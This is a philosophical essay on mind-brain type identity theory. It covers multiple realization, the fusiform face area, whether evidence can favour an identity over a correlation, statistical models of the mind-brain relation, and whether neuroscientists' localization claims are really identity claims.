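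Bechtel and McCauley offer a way to avoid this, although they don't present it as a test. They say that when researchers discover two mechanisms for similar functions, psychologists have a reason to look for differences in behaviour that would justify splitting the function too. If animals with different mechanisms differ in an ability that nobody had noticed, the finer classification has led to a discovery. If careful experiments find no difference, the defender has no reason to split the function except to save the identity.

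Researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferrets early in development, so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, which seems to show that one function can have two structures. Levin (2016), reviewing Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book*, summarises their reply that structure and function had changed together. The rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, and the closer their vision came to normal, the more the cells in their auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble visual cortex.

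This supports identifying the function with a certain arrangement of cells, wherever in the brain it lies. It counts against identifying the function with activity in the visual cortex, since these ferrets used other tissue. Levin also asks whether such an arrangement is a physical kind. If researchers classify cells as alike because the cells do the same work, the "structural" description is a functional one, and they learn little from the match.

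### Conditions for genuine multiple realization

Some physical differences are obviously irrelevant. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't realize the function of pulling corks in two ways, because both metals are rigid enough to do the job in the same way. Polger and Shapiro therefore set conditions that a case must meet. They state them in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), published by the American Philosophical Association. Things of types A and B realize a kind in different ways if:

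1. One science or model puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another science or model puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between As and Bs is distinct from the variation that the first already allows within its kind.

A waiter's corkscrew has a single hinged lever, while another common design has two. The two designs meet the first condition because both pull corks, and the second because an engineer would classify their levers differently. They meet the third because the levers remove the cork in each, and the fourth because they differ by more than two waiter's corkscrews of slightly different lengths do. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one fail the third condition, because the difference between the metals isn't part of what makes either object a corkscrew.

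Hunger in humans and octopuses probably meets the second of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. Whether it meets the first depends on whether any serious psychological theory uses a kind of hunger that includes both. The third requires the differences between the two brains to be differences in how they produce the search for food, and Putnam offered no evidence about this. His example is therefore unproven under these conditions, but not refuted.

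Shapiro had earlier argued that multiple realization faces a dilemma. If two mechanisms share most of the properties that matter to a function, they are not really different realizations of it. If they share hardly any, few interesting laws will be true of both. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but Shapiro calls such generalisations "numbingly dull".

Some generalizations about function are informative even though the underlying neural events could differ from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which an American who has just seen a car crash runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be another 1. The prediction holds regardless of how the person learned the emergency number or came to know about the crash, although different ways of learning these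 things could involve different series of neural events. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) defends functional kinds more generally, arguing that some of them are central to a range of successful models of cognition.

Different structures can also have exactly the same effect. In what Aizawa calls *compensatory differences*, a change in one property makes up for a change in another. For example, doubling the length of a wire doubles its electrical resistance, and doubling its cross-sectional area halves it again. The longer, thicker wire has exactly the same resistance as the original, so even a finer description of the function can't distinguish them. Not every difference in structure therefore comes with a difference in function.

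One function may have several structures even within the human brain. Carrie Figdor points to scans in which different areas are active during the same task, either in different people or in one person on different occasions. Neuroscientists use the term *degeneracy* for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Degeneracy is a bigger problem for type identity than the octopus, because restricting the claim to humans doesn't remove it. Recovery after brain damage could be another example, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the recovered ability is usually worse than the original, so a defender of type identity can say that the tissue that takes over doesn't perform quite the same function.

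### Narrower identities

Another reply to Putnam is to make the identities more local. David Lewis compared the problem to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless the first is about this week and the second about last week. In the same way, hunger could be one state in humans and another in octopuses. Temperature is a common precedent from physics. The temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but a vacuum can have a temperature even though it contains no molecules.

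Local identities are enough for most research on the human brain. But accepting only local identities means giving up the claim that hunger in general is a physical kind, and a critic will ask what human and octopus hunger share that makes them both hunger. Jaegwon Kim answered that they play the same causal role. His answer is close to Putnam's, though Kim denied that sharing a causal role made them a single scientific kind.

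Splitting can also go too far. If brains differ from person to person, the theorist may need a separate identity claim for each person, and if one person's brain changes, a separate claim for each period of her life. Ronald Endicott objected that such narrow kinds are hardly kinds at all. The theory would amount to a list of token identities, and a researcher who studied one brain could predict nothing about the next.

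Polger and Shapiro end up with a mixed picture, in which some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and others are multiply realized. Levin finds many of their arguments convincing, but worries that identity "may come too easily" for them. They leave room for a silicon machine to have parts that are relevantly like a human brain's. If silicon and neurons can count as the same physical kind, it is hard to see what would count as two. (The same difficulty arises when two artificial neural networks solve one task in different ways.)

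### The fusiform face area

The fusiform gyrus is a long fold on the underside of the brain. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, to test whether part of it specialises in faces. Fifteen people looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In twelve of the people, a region of the gyrus responded significantly more strongly to the faces. The region became known as the *fusiform face area*.

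Its position varies from person to person, so the researchers located it in each individual before testing it with other pictures. Five people did the first two comparisons below, and five others did the remaining two.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Intact faces and scrambled ones, in two tones | The region responds to simple features such as brightness |
| Faces and houses | It distinguishes members of any category |
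| Faces with the hair hidden and hands | It responds to any part of a human body |
| Matching successive faces and matching successive hands | Faces attract more attention |

The region responded more strongly to faces every time. Kanwisher and her colleagues concluded that it is "selectively involved in the perception of faces". Wright and colleagues point out that defenders of heuristic identity theory, rather than Kanwisher's group, restated this as an identity between recognising faces and the area's activity.

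The restated claim needs a structural description of the area, but the usual description is partly functional. Researchers find the area by looking for tissue that responds more to faces than to objects, so they can't count that stronger response as a discovery. But the method doesn't guarantee that the area also responds more to faces than to hands, or that it does nothing else.

Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their colleagues proposed that the face area distinguishes between similar things that a person has learned to tell apart. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, which would explain the original results. In 1999 they trained people to recognise "greebles", invented objects that share a basic shape, and found that activity in the right face area increased for upright greebles compared with inverted ones. A year later they found that car experts' face areas responded more to cars,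 and bird experts' more to birds. If this is the same kind of activity as in face perception, the structural state occurs without face perception.

Critics replied that greebles and birds look somewhat like faces, and that the effects were small compared with the response to real faces. Attention could also explain some of the effects, since car experts find cars interesting. Assaf Harel and his colleagues reported in 2010 that car experts' extra activity extended far beyond the face area, and that it shrank when the cars were irrelevant to the task.

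In 2001 James Haxby and his colleagues looked at the pattern of activity across many small pieces of cortex instead of its average strength. Six people saw pictures of faces, cats, several kinds of manufactured object and scrambled images. The pattern showed which category a person was looking at, even after the researchers left out the tissue that responded most strongly to that category. Information about faces is therefore distributed beyond the face area. Tissue that responded most to one category also carried information about the others, so the face area contains information about more than faces. This doesn't establish that the brain uses all of this information, because researchers may be able to read things from the pattern that the brain itself doesn't use.

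People with prosopagnosia can't recognise familiar faces, often because of brain damage. One patient, P.S., lost the ability after an accident. In 2003 Bruno Rossion and his colleagues found that her right fusiform face area still responded more to faces than to objects, although the accident had damaged another face-selective region further back on that side. If recognising whose face it is were simply activity in the right fusiform face area, she should have been able to do it. She could still tell that a face was a face, so her case doesn't rule out that this activity is identical with detecting faces. A patient called C.K. was very poor at recognising objects but recognised faces normally, which suggests that recognising faces doesn't depend on everything the brain needs for recognising objects.

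In 2012 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues electrically stimulated face-selective parts of the fusiform gyrus in a patient who had electrodes in his brain because of epilepsy. He said that the doctor's face had changed into somebody else's, and he noticed much less change in other things. In 2017 another team reported that a patient saw faces on ordinary objects, including a box, when face-selective tissue was stimulated. These are only two patients, and a current can spread. But producing the activity with no face in view, and finding that the patient sees one, is a demanding test of the identity, because we would not expect that result if the tissue merely responded to faces.

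Faces also produce strong responses in the occipital face area, which P.S. had lost on the right, and in the superior temporal sulcus. Haxby and his colleagues suggested in 2000 that the fusiform area processes stable features, such as those that reveal identity, while the superior temporal sulcus processes changing ones, such as expressions and gaze direction. If so, "perceiving a face" covers several processes, and the fusiform area performs at most some of them.

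Researchers agree that the area responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, but they disagree about why. Monkeys have similar regions, where researchers can record from single cells. In 2023 Kasper Vinken and his colleagues reported that they could predict how strongly such a cell preferred faces from its responses to non-face objects. They concluded that these cells respond to general visual features that faces have in abundance. If so, a cell could be very useful for recognising faces even though what it does also applies to other objects.

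### What to do when a region does more than its label says

Someone who wanted to keep an identity could look for a more general function that covers all the region's activities. Gauthier's proposal does this by treating face and car recognition as examples of one process. The original identity is then false, and the one that replaces it makes its own predictions. For instance, a birdwatcher who loses the area should become worse at telling apart both birds and faces. As with V4, an identity with too general a function, such as processing shapes, would be hard to refute.

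Perhaps the function depends on context, so that the same activity contributes to recognising a face when certain other areas are active and a car when others are. The region's activity is not identical to either function, but recognising a face might still be identical to the region's activity together with that of the other areas. Some philosophers similarly distinguish the *core* realizer of a mental state from its *total* realizer, which includes everything else the state requires. The researcher should specify the contexts before the experiment. Otherwise, she can explain any unexpected response by saying that the context was different.

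An area that seems to have several functions might contain smaller regions that each have only one. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of a very large number of neurons, so cells for faces and cells for cars could lie side by side and look like a single area with two functions. We could then still identify a structure with each function, but the structure would be a smaller region, not the whole area. Rankin McGugin and colleagues tested this idea in 2012 with higher-resolution scans and found that people who were better at distinguishing cars still had stronger responses to cars in highly face-selective parts of the area. This makes a simple division between face and car regions less likely, although even these scans could not separate individual cells.

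A *network* is the natural choice if several regions work together to recognise faces. The proposal is then that recognising a face is identical to activity across the network, which the fusiform area's activity partly constitutes. This fits P.S., whose network was damaged although her right fusiform area still responded. Choosing a network doesn't guarantee a one-to-one match, because the same regions could also work together when someone recognises a car. The claim would then have to specify the network's pattern of activity as well as its regions.

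## Can evidence favour an identity over a correlation?

Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity across the brain's face network that occurred whenever someone recognised a face, and at no other time. A sceptic could accept all their data and still hold that the activity and the recognition are two distinct processes that always occur together.

In 1966, Jaegwon Kim objected to the identity theory on the grounds that an identity statement has no factual content beyond that of the matching correlation statement. McCauley and Bechtel quote him as writing that there is "no conceivable observation that would confirm or refute the identity but not the ...". He meant a strict correlation, in which a person is in pain when and only when they are in a specific brain state. David Chalmers has used a version of the objection against neuroscientific theories of consciousness, but it applies equally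 to claims about speech or vision.

Kim's statement is too strong for looser correlations. The tides and the moon, for example, have different locations, so they cannot be identical, but they are still correlated. The hard case is a proposed identity for which no such comparison has revealed a difference.

### Is the objection asking for too much?

Bechtel and McCauley first replied that objectors set an impossible standard by demanding proof beyond a shadow of a doubt. They also accused the objectors of reviving verificationism, roughly the doctrine that a statement means no more than the observations that could verify it. Wright and colleagues answer that objectors are asking for any reason at all to prefer the identity to the correlation, not for certainty.

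That is a fair defence of Kim's point about observations. It is a weaker defence of his claim about factual content, because two statements can differ in factual content even if no observation could show which is true. "There is one process here" and "there are two processes here that never separate" seem to be such a pair.

Bechtel and McCauley also point out that neuroscientists routinely match mental states one to one with physical states. Wright and colleagues reply that even a perfect match is not an identity. Let f be a function that assigns a physical state to each mental state. It is *one-to-one* if it never assigns the same physical state to two mental states, and *onto* if it assigns every physical state under consideration to some mental state. Suppose a cloakroom issues a different numbered ticket for each coat. The function from coats to issued tickets is one-to-one and onto,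 but no coat is a ticket. Type identity requires a match of this kind, but the match alone doesn't establish identity, which also requires that f(x) = x for every mental state x.

### What is the rival hypothesis?

The identity implies the correlation, so the correlation can't be less probable than the identity. The real rival is a strict correlation *without* identity. Call the identity I, this rival N, and some piece of evidence E. Probability theory then gives:

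P(I | E) / P(N | E) = [P(E | I) / P(E | N)] × [P(I) / P(N)]

The left side compares how probable the two hypotheses are once we have the evidence, and the last fraction compares how probable they were before. The middle fraction compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. If it equals 1, the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Kim's objection amounts to claiming that it always equals 1.

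But N covers several possibilities, and some of them make their own predictions. If the same music is heard in the kitchen and the bedroom, there may be two radios tuned to one station (a common cause), a kitchen radio driving a separate loudspeaker in the bedroom (causation), or one radio and a thin wall (identity). If there were two radios, switching off the one in the kitchen would leave the music playing in the bedroom. If there were a bedroom loudspeaker, unplugging it would leave the music playing in the kitchen. Similar experiments on the brain can count against ordinary common causes and ordinary causation. If activity in one area merely causes a process elsewhere, a surgeon might be able to interrupt the process without changing the activity.

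A sceptic can still claim that there are two radios, linked so that nothing anyone does could separate them. No experiment counts against that version of N, because the sceptic has defined it so that none could.

### Predictions that a bare correlation does not make

McCauley and Bechtel's later reply concedes a good deal. They call Kim's point about confirmation "perfectly uncontroversial" and ask what the direct confirmation of an identity could possibly be. In their view, an identity earns its support indirectly, through the success of the explanatory hypotheses that it contributes to. (Its usefulness in starting research is a separate matter and, as the case of V1 showed, a poor guide to its truth.)

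They may have conceded too much. Claude's identification of the mitochondrion as the cell's power plant gave microscopists reason to expect membranes inside it, since the energy-releasing reactions needed them, and Palade found them. Someone who believed only that mitochondria and these reactions always turn up in the same cells would have had no such reason, because two things can occur together without sharing any particular feature. The discovery was therefore more probable given the identity than given the correlation alone, and the middle fraction was greater than 1.

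The sceptic can respond by adding the new discovery to her correlation. She now says that mitochondria and the site of the reactions are distinct but always occur together and both contain membranes. She can do the same after every discovery. To do it beforehand, she would have to work out what would be true if the two were one thing, and then deny that they are.

Her enriched hypothesis is now that two distinct things share every observable property. If they share every property whatsoever, the identity of indiscernibles implies that they are one. She can reject that principle, as many philosophers do, or say that the things differ in some undetectable way. Both positions are consistent, but by then successful predictions have ruled out every weaker correlation. The remaining dispute is about how seriously to take a hypothesis whose predictions are all taken from its competitor.

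### Identity as the best explanation

The philosophers Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin argue that an identity is the best explanation of a strict correlation. In outline:

1. Pain and a certain brain state always occur together.
2. If they are one state, neither could occur without the other.
3. If they are two states, something else has to account for their never separating, such as a special law of nature.
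4. The identity accounts for the correlation better, so it is probably true.

A neighbour who notices that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens always leave town on the same day may wonder whether they are business partners. Once she learns that they are the same man, she no longer needs to explain why they leave together.

Kim described this line of thought himself in 1966. A correlation "cries out for an explanation", he wrote, while it is nonsense to ask why Cicero is Tully, since these are two names for one Roman. By 2005 he doubted that identities explain anything. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, a paper about identities as things that explain and as things to be explained, sets out the dispute with an example from the philosopher Ned Block:

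1. Physics explains why lowering the average kinetic energy of H₂O molecules makes them form a lattice.
2. Water is H₂O, its temperature is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and freezing is the formation of the lattice.
3. So lowering the temperature of water makes it freeze.

Kim objected that the second step only redescribes. If freezing is lattice formation, physics had already explained the only fact to be explained, and the identities let us restate it in everyday words. Block replied that "explains why" is an opaque context, like "believes that". A physicist could know why the molecules form a lattice and still not know why water freezes, so an identity can improve her understanding even if it introduces no new fact.

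Morris accepts that Block's reply makes it possible for identities to explain, but notes that it doesn't show that their explanations are the best available. He also finds a tension in the common view that identities explain other things and cannot themselves be explained. If "water is H₂O" counts as an explanation of why there is water in a glass that contains H₂O, it is hard to see why the following should not count as one too:

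- Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne.
- Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens.
- So Mark Twain is Sam Clemens.

Both arguments use an identity to get from one description to another. An identity theorist might insist that an identity only expresses the fact that a thing is itself, which nobody can explain. Morris replies that this fact is also useless for explaining why water freezes. The trivial fact needs no explanation, but an identity can explain something only when taken as a substantive claim that connects two descriptions, and it then makes sense to ask for an explanation of that claim.

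Another defence is that identities are necessary, and that only what could have been otherwise has an explanation. But Morris points out that mathematicians explain necessary truths. Also, if pain is necessarily a certain brain state, the correlation between them is necessary too, yet the identity theorist claims to have explained it.

Morris does not think any of this refutes the identity theory. The explanation of why Twain is Clemens is shallow, and someone who lacked it would have no reason to doubt that they are one man. McCauley and Bechtel can therefore keep most of their reply, but they overstate the contrast when they say that correlations call for explanation and identities can't be explained.

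The neighbour's case suggests why the argument has some force even if Kim is right about redescription. She has stopped asking why the two men travel together because the question assumed that there were two men. If there were two, the question would still need an answer. N includes the correlation, so it predicts the correlation as well as the identity does. But two distinct states could be related in countless ways, and perfect agreement is only one of them, so N should start with a low probability unless something independent, such as a known law, makes the agreement likely. The argument from explanation thus affects the last fraction in the formula. How low the starting probability should be is a matter of judgement, and a dualist who already believes in laws connecting minds with brains will put it higher.

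The argument also works only if there is a strict correlation to explain. None of the brain areas discussed so far provides one, not even the fusiform face area.

### Simplicity

Smart defended his identity theory by appealing to simplicity. An identity requires only one state, whereas a correlation requires two and an extra law to connect them. Block's case for identities includes the related claim that they give us new explanations without taking away any old ones or raising new puzzles.

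Anyone who judged by simplicity alone would accept too many identities. In a stock philosophical example, which is only roughly true, every creature with a heart has kidneys, and every creature with kidneys has a heart. Positing one property would be simpler than positing two, but having a heart is not the same property as having kidneys, since hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. Researchers therefore have to look for differences of this kind before they appeal to simplicity. After that, simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations, and scientists already use it to reject endless hypotheses about undetectable duplicates. McCauley's earlier complaint still applies to anyone who treats the simpler hypothesis as established and stops looking for differences.

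### Two statistical models

Measurements of brains and behaviour never match perfectly, partly because both contain errors. The psychologist Rogier Kievit and his colleagues therefore treated the relation between mind and brain as a problem of measurement. In *Mind the gap* (2011), they complained that researchers usually calculate correlation coefficients without saying what relation they think the coefficients reveal. They translated two philosophical theories into statistical models that make different predictions.

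The two theories are the identity theory and *supervenience*, the view that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, although the same mental state may have different physical bases. Both models use a *latent variable*, θ, which is a quantity, such as general intelligence, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from several measurements. The behavioural measures, such as test scores, are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the neural measures, such as the volumes of brain regions, are x₁, x₂ and so on.

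In the identity model, both kinds of measure depend on the one latent variable:

yᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

xⱼ = κⱼθ + δⱼ

The loadings λᵢ and κⱼ express how strongly each measure depends on θ. The errors εᵢ and δⱼ are unrelated to θ and to one another. The measures are like a mercury thermometer and a digital one in the same room. They work differently and each is a little inaccurate, but both readings rise when the room gets warmer.

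In the supervenience model, the neural measures jointly determine θ, and only the behavioural measures depend on it:

θ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

yᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ

The weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on give each neural measure's contribution, and ζ stands for whatever the chosen measures leave out. This model allows multiple realization. If two regions have equal weights, a person with a large first region and a small second one can have the same θ as a person with the reverse.

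The models differ in the *covariances* they predict, meaning how far two measures vary together across people. If θ has a variance of 1, the predictions for any two different measures are:

| Covariance between | Identity model | Supervenience model |
|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural measures | λᵢλₖ | λᵢλₖ |
| A behavioural and a neural measure | λᵢκⱼ | λᵢ × cov(θ, xⱼ) |
| Two neural measures | κⱼκₖ | Any value |

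The last row matters most. Suppose two neural measures each correlate 0.6 with intelligence. If the identity model is right, they must correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other, because θ is the only thing they have in common. If the supervenience model is right, they might not correlate at all, just as savings and house value both contribute to a household's wealth but need not rise and fall together.

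Kievit and colleagues illustrated the method with personality test scores, intelligence tests and neurological measures. Kievit developed the approach further in his doctoral thesis, *Turtles all the way down* (2014). According to IOPS, a graduate school for psychometrics, he concluded from applications in several domains that supervenience agrees best with theory and data. He takes the relation between brain and mind to be fundamentally asymmetrical, whereas an identity would be symmetrical.

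### Does the identity model test identity?

In *HIT on the Psychometric Approach* (2011), Daniel Burnston, Benjamin Sheredos and William Bechtel replied from the standpoint of heuristic identity theory. They agreed that theories of mind and brain should bear on current research instead of waiting for a finished neuroscience, but rejected Kievit and colleagues' proposal for achieving this. Their own example, as Wright and colleagues report, was the identity of face recognition with activity in the fusiform face area. On the heuristic theory, a badly fitting model would prompt researchers to revise something, perhaps the choice of brain measures or the definition of the function. Kievit and colleagues responded in *Modeling mind and matter* (2011), where they took the commentaries on their proposal to suggest that models guided by philosophical concepts were workable.

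A more basic problem is that a good fit can't distinguish identity from perfect correlation. The identity model has the same form as a common-cause model. Two distinct variables, one mental and one neural, that were always equal would produce the same covariances in the table as the single variable θ, so no amount of data could favour one variable over two. This is a statistical form of Kim's objection. A good fit could still count against a looser relation. If the mental and neural variables were distinct and correlated only 0.7, the covariances between behavioural and neural measures would be smaller than the identity model predicts. The method can therefore distinguish an imperfect relation from a perfect one obscured by measurement error, which an ordinary correlation coefficient can't do.

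A bad fit doesn't refute every identity either. The total value of the money in a purse is the value of the coins plus the value of the notes. Across many purses, those two values may be unrelated, so the identity model would fit badly even though the identity holds, and the supervenience model would fit perfectly with ζ at zero. Similarly, a mental property might be identical to a combination of neural properties that don't correlate with one another. The bad fit would instead refute the assumption that each neural measure separately gauges the same quantity. Brain volumes measured in different regions seem more like the values of coins and notes, which add up to a total, than like the readings of several thermometers, which all measure one temperature.

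Finally, covariances of this kind describe differences between people, while most identity claims about brain areas concern what happens within a person. Relations between people and within a person can even have opposite signs, an instance of Simpson's paradox, which Kievit also studied. For example, skilled typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Even a perfect correlation between people's brain volumes and their test scores would therefore be weak evidence that a person's solving a problem is a particular kind of activity in her brain.

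## Are these claims identities, or only claims about location?

Kim assumed that people claim identities between mind and brain, and asked how they could have evidence for them. Wright and colleagues doubt that neuroscientists make such claims. They think researchers say where in the brain an operation happens, or which parts contribute to it, and that philosophers have mistaken these statements for identity claims. If they are right, a difference in properties between a structure and a function may refute a claim that no researcher has made.

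Defenders of heuristic identity theory rely on a handful of cases from research on mind and brain, mainly vision, memory and face recognition. Wright and colleagues thought these were too few to establish a common strategy, so they looked for another case. They chose research on reward because it has a clear starting date, combines psychology with neuroscience and progressed quickly. They expected it to support the theory.

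### An electrode in the wrong place

In 1950 Robert Heath's team at Tulane University began testing whether electrical stimulation of the brain could treat schizophrenia. By the summer of 1952 they had operated on 24 patients, who were conscious and could describe what they felt. Four received current in the septal area, deep in the brain, and used words such as "jovial" and "euphoric". Heath was interested in alertness and overlooked the importance of these reports.

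Meanwhile, Peter Milner and Seth Sharpless at McGill University were stimulating a system in the rat's brainstem that helps control wakefulness. They hoped the current would motivate the rats, but the rats disliked it. James Olds joined the laboratory in the autumn of 1953, and Milner taught him the technique. One of Olds's first rats behaved as if the current were a reward. X-rays showed that the electrode had missed its target and ended up near the septal area.

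Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. One rat pressed it 7,500 times in twelve hours. Another pressed it for twenty-four hours, at up to 2,000 presses an hour, and the highest rates were close to 5,000. The most reliable results came from the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that Olds called the brain's "pleasure center" in 1956. Other laboratories found similar effects in animals from snails to horses, and confirmed that the current could motivate an animal as food motivates a hungry one.

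Researchers also wanted to know which chemical signals were involved. In 1956 Olds and two colleagues found that certain tranquillisers weakened the effect of the current. These drugs interfere with a family of signalling chemicals that includes noradrenaline and dopamine. Most researchers at first favoured noradrenaline, partly because Larry Stein and C. David Wise reported in 1969 that rats stopped stimulating themselves when given a drug that kept dopamine from turning into noradrenaline.

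In the 1970s the evidence shifted towards dopamine. Drugs that blocked dopamine suppressed the rats' pressing, but in several experiments the rats kept pressing after researchers had blocked the production of noradrenaline or destroyed cells that supply it to the front of the brain.

In this history, as in the search for the visual centre, one candidate replaced another. If heuristic identity theory describes the history correctly, the early papers should contain claims such as "pleasure is activity in the medial forebrain bundle" or "reward is the release of noradrenaline".

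### What the researchers wrote

Wright and colleagues found no such claims in the major reports. They found three main kinds of statement instead:

- *Correlation.* Heath and a colleague described a correlation between activity in parts of the brain and emotional behaviour.
- *Location.* Olds and Milner speculated that certain structures "may provide the locus for the reward phenomenon".
- *Causal role.* They also thought that they had perhaps found a system whose function is "to produce a rewarding effect on behavior".

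The papers on noradrenaline are similar. One reported that reward in a certain region "has a noradrenergic basis", and Stein and Wise wrote that the release of noradrenaline was responsible "at least in part" for the current's effect on behaviour.

The causal statements can't be identity claims as they stand, since a cause is distinct from its effect. But people sometimes use causal language when the relation is really identity. For example, it is a mistake to say that the motion of molecules produces the heat in a bowl of soup, because the motion is the heat. The philosopher Paul Churchland named this mistake after Betty Crocker, the brand of a cookbook that described heat this way. So the researchers' wording is good evidence of what they claimed, but weaker evidence of how reward and the brain are related.

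Wright and colleagues reject the explanation that psychologists in the 1950s were reluctant to mention mental states because behaviourists had taught them to study only behaviour. They note that Olds wrote freely about love, fear, pain and pleasure. A defender who said that the research was too immature for anyone to propose an identity would be agreeing with Causey that identities come late, whereas the heuristic theory says that they come early.

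### Memory and faces

These results led Wright and colleagues to reread the cases that the theory's defenders had used. Bechtel had called a hypothesis by the psychologist Endel Tulving a model example of a heuristic identity claim. Tulving and his collaborators proposed that the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is more involved than the right in storing memories of new events, and that the right is more involved in recalling them later.

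"More involved than" can't mean "identical to", because identity doesn't come in degrees. If the left side is more involved in storing a memory than the right, the right may still be involved, in which case storing the memory is not the same process as activity on the left. Wright and colleagues add that Bechtel himself describes the areas as "responsible for" these operations, which is not an identity claim either.

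The identity claim about the fusiform face area likewise came from the theory's defenders. The experimenters had written only that the area was "selectively involved" in perceiving faces. Nine years later, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The fusiform face area*, still called it a region "specialized for the perception of faces". A region can be specialized for perceiving faces without the region, or its activity, being identical to everything involved in perceiving them.

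Part of the confusion comes from the verb "identify". In a 1956 diagram, Olds wrote that the labels "identify the centers", meaning that the labels name the centers. A researcher who identifies the brain areas involved in a task has found those areas, but has not thereby said that the areas, or their activity, are the task. Bechtel and McCauley use the verb in both ways in their history of research on vision.

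Wright and colleagues conclude that the theory faces a dilemma. If "identity" is broad enough to include correlation, location and causal role, the theory describes what scientists do, but it is not a theory of identity. If it has its ordinary strict meaning, the theory is about identity but doesn't describe what scientists do. To escape the dilemma, a defender needs a claim of strict identity that scientists actually make.

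### Two ways to say where an operation happens

Bechtel and Hamilton (2007) thought that localization claims were exactly that. In a passage that Wright and colleagues quote, they argue that these claims are identity claims because the same entity has a certain structure and performs a certain operation. Whether this is right depends on which of two sentences a researcher has in mind:

1. Part p performs operation O.
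2. The part with structure S is the part that performs operation O.

In symbols, where "ιx" means "the one thing x such that":

1. O(p)
2. ιx S(x) = ιx O(x)

"Part p performs O" is like "Maria delivers the post", which can be true even if other people deliver the post too. The other sentence is like "the woman at number 12 is the person who delivers the post", which is true only if exactly one woman lives there, exactly one person delivers the post, and they are the same person.

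Wright and colleagues reply that localization claims only attribute an operation to a part. Someone could add an equals sign by writing that something performs O and that this thing is p:

∃x(O(x) ∧ x = p)

Here "∃x" means "there is something x such that". But this formula is logically equivalent to O(p), so the equals sign adds nothing. That is correct, but "the part that performs O" also implies that no other part does:

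O(p) ∧ ∀y(O(y) → y = p)

Some researchers did make this stronger claim. Ferrier and Munk disagreed about which part of the brain was the visual centre. If each had meant only that some visual processing happened in his favoured region, both could have been right. Tulving's hypothesis and Stein and Wise's "at least in part" aren't exclusive in this way.

Bechtel and Hamilton are therefore right about some localization claims. But they also say that these are identity claims in the sense of the mind-brain identity theory, and that doesn't follow. The woman at number 12 may be the person who delivers the post, but living at number 12 is not delivering the post. The sentence about her is a *part identity*, which equates objects, whereas Place and Smart equated processes. Wright and colleagues point out that a follower of Descartes could place the soul in the brain's pineal gland without believing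 that the mind is physical.

A *process identity* needs the separate claim that a certain activity of the part is the performance of the operation. Bechtel's lecture *Mechanism and Phenomenal Experience* first equates having an experience with certain processing, then makes a further identity claim about which part of the brain carries out that processing. A researcher could accept the claim about the part and reject the one about the process.

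Neither sentence supports a *type identity*. *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, a post on the Brains Blog, supposes that V1 is in nearly the same place in everyone. Even then, its cells might be organised differently in different people and still do the same work. Similarly, every town's sorting office may be beside the railway station, but one may sort letters by hand and another by machine.

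### What is at the same level as what?

Philosophers of mechanism often speak of levels. In one sense, levels depend on composition, so a brain area is at a higher level than the cells that make it up. Bechtel and Hamilton held that a part and the operation it performs are at the same level. In 2011, Burnston, Sheredos and Bechtel said that the identities which finally succeed are between things at the same level. They expected researchers to divide face recognition into simpler processes and assign some of these to areas such as the fusiform face area.

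Wright and colleagues object that this abandons the original theory, in which identities connect psychology with neuroscience across levels. For example, the identities were supposed to link psychiatrists' research on the inability to feel pleasure in people with schizophrenia to pharmacologists' research on how opioids act in a small part of the brain. Wright and colleagues also doubt that the simpler operations still belong to psychology. Certain cells produce myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres, but producing myelin isn't part of thinking.

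The change is smaller than it seems because "level" has another sense. *Explanatory Pluralism* (2013), a text on McCauley's website, refers to connections between theories at different explanatory levels. Two such theories can describe one thing, as a tailor and a chemist can both describe a shirt. But nothing can be at two levels of composition in the same mechanism. If x is y and x is one component of a mechanism, the indiscernibility of identicals implies that y is that component too. A true identity must therefore hold within one level of composition, even when the two descriptions come from different sciences.

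Myelin is also a poor example, since psychologists do study some component operations, such as keeping colours constant under changing light. But Wright and colleagues are right that researchers can assign a finely divided operation to a part only after they have divided the function, so such a claim can't be what started the research. The identities that started it were cruder, and many were bound to fail because they equated a whole activity with the activity of one component.

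### Why a whole is not one of its parts

Seeing involves the eyes, a relay in the middle of the brain and many areas of the cortex. The analysis of contours in V1 is one of the many operations that make up seeing.

A whole activity can't be identical with each of the operations that constitute it, because if a is b and a is c, then b is c. If seeing were identical to both activity in V1 and activity in V4, activity in V1 would be activity in V4. But the two happen in different places, so seeing could be identical to at most one of them. If it were identical to one, the other could not be a distinct part of it.

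The same reasoning applies to a rat working for electric current. The current excites nerve fibres, cells release dopamine, other cells respond, and the rat presses the bar again. The dopamine release ends before the sequence does, so it can't be the whole sequence. It might still be identical to one component of what psychologists call reward, but a researcher would have to say which.

A whole activity could be identical to all its component operations taken together, as they are actually organised. This identity is compatible with constitution, because it doesn't equate any single component with the whole. But a researcher can't learn from it what any particular part does.

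### Location is not simple either

Wright and colleagues recommend that mechanists stop talking about identity and limit themselves to dividing functions into operations and locating those operations. This avoids claiming too much, but it assumes that each part has its own operation.

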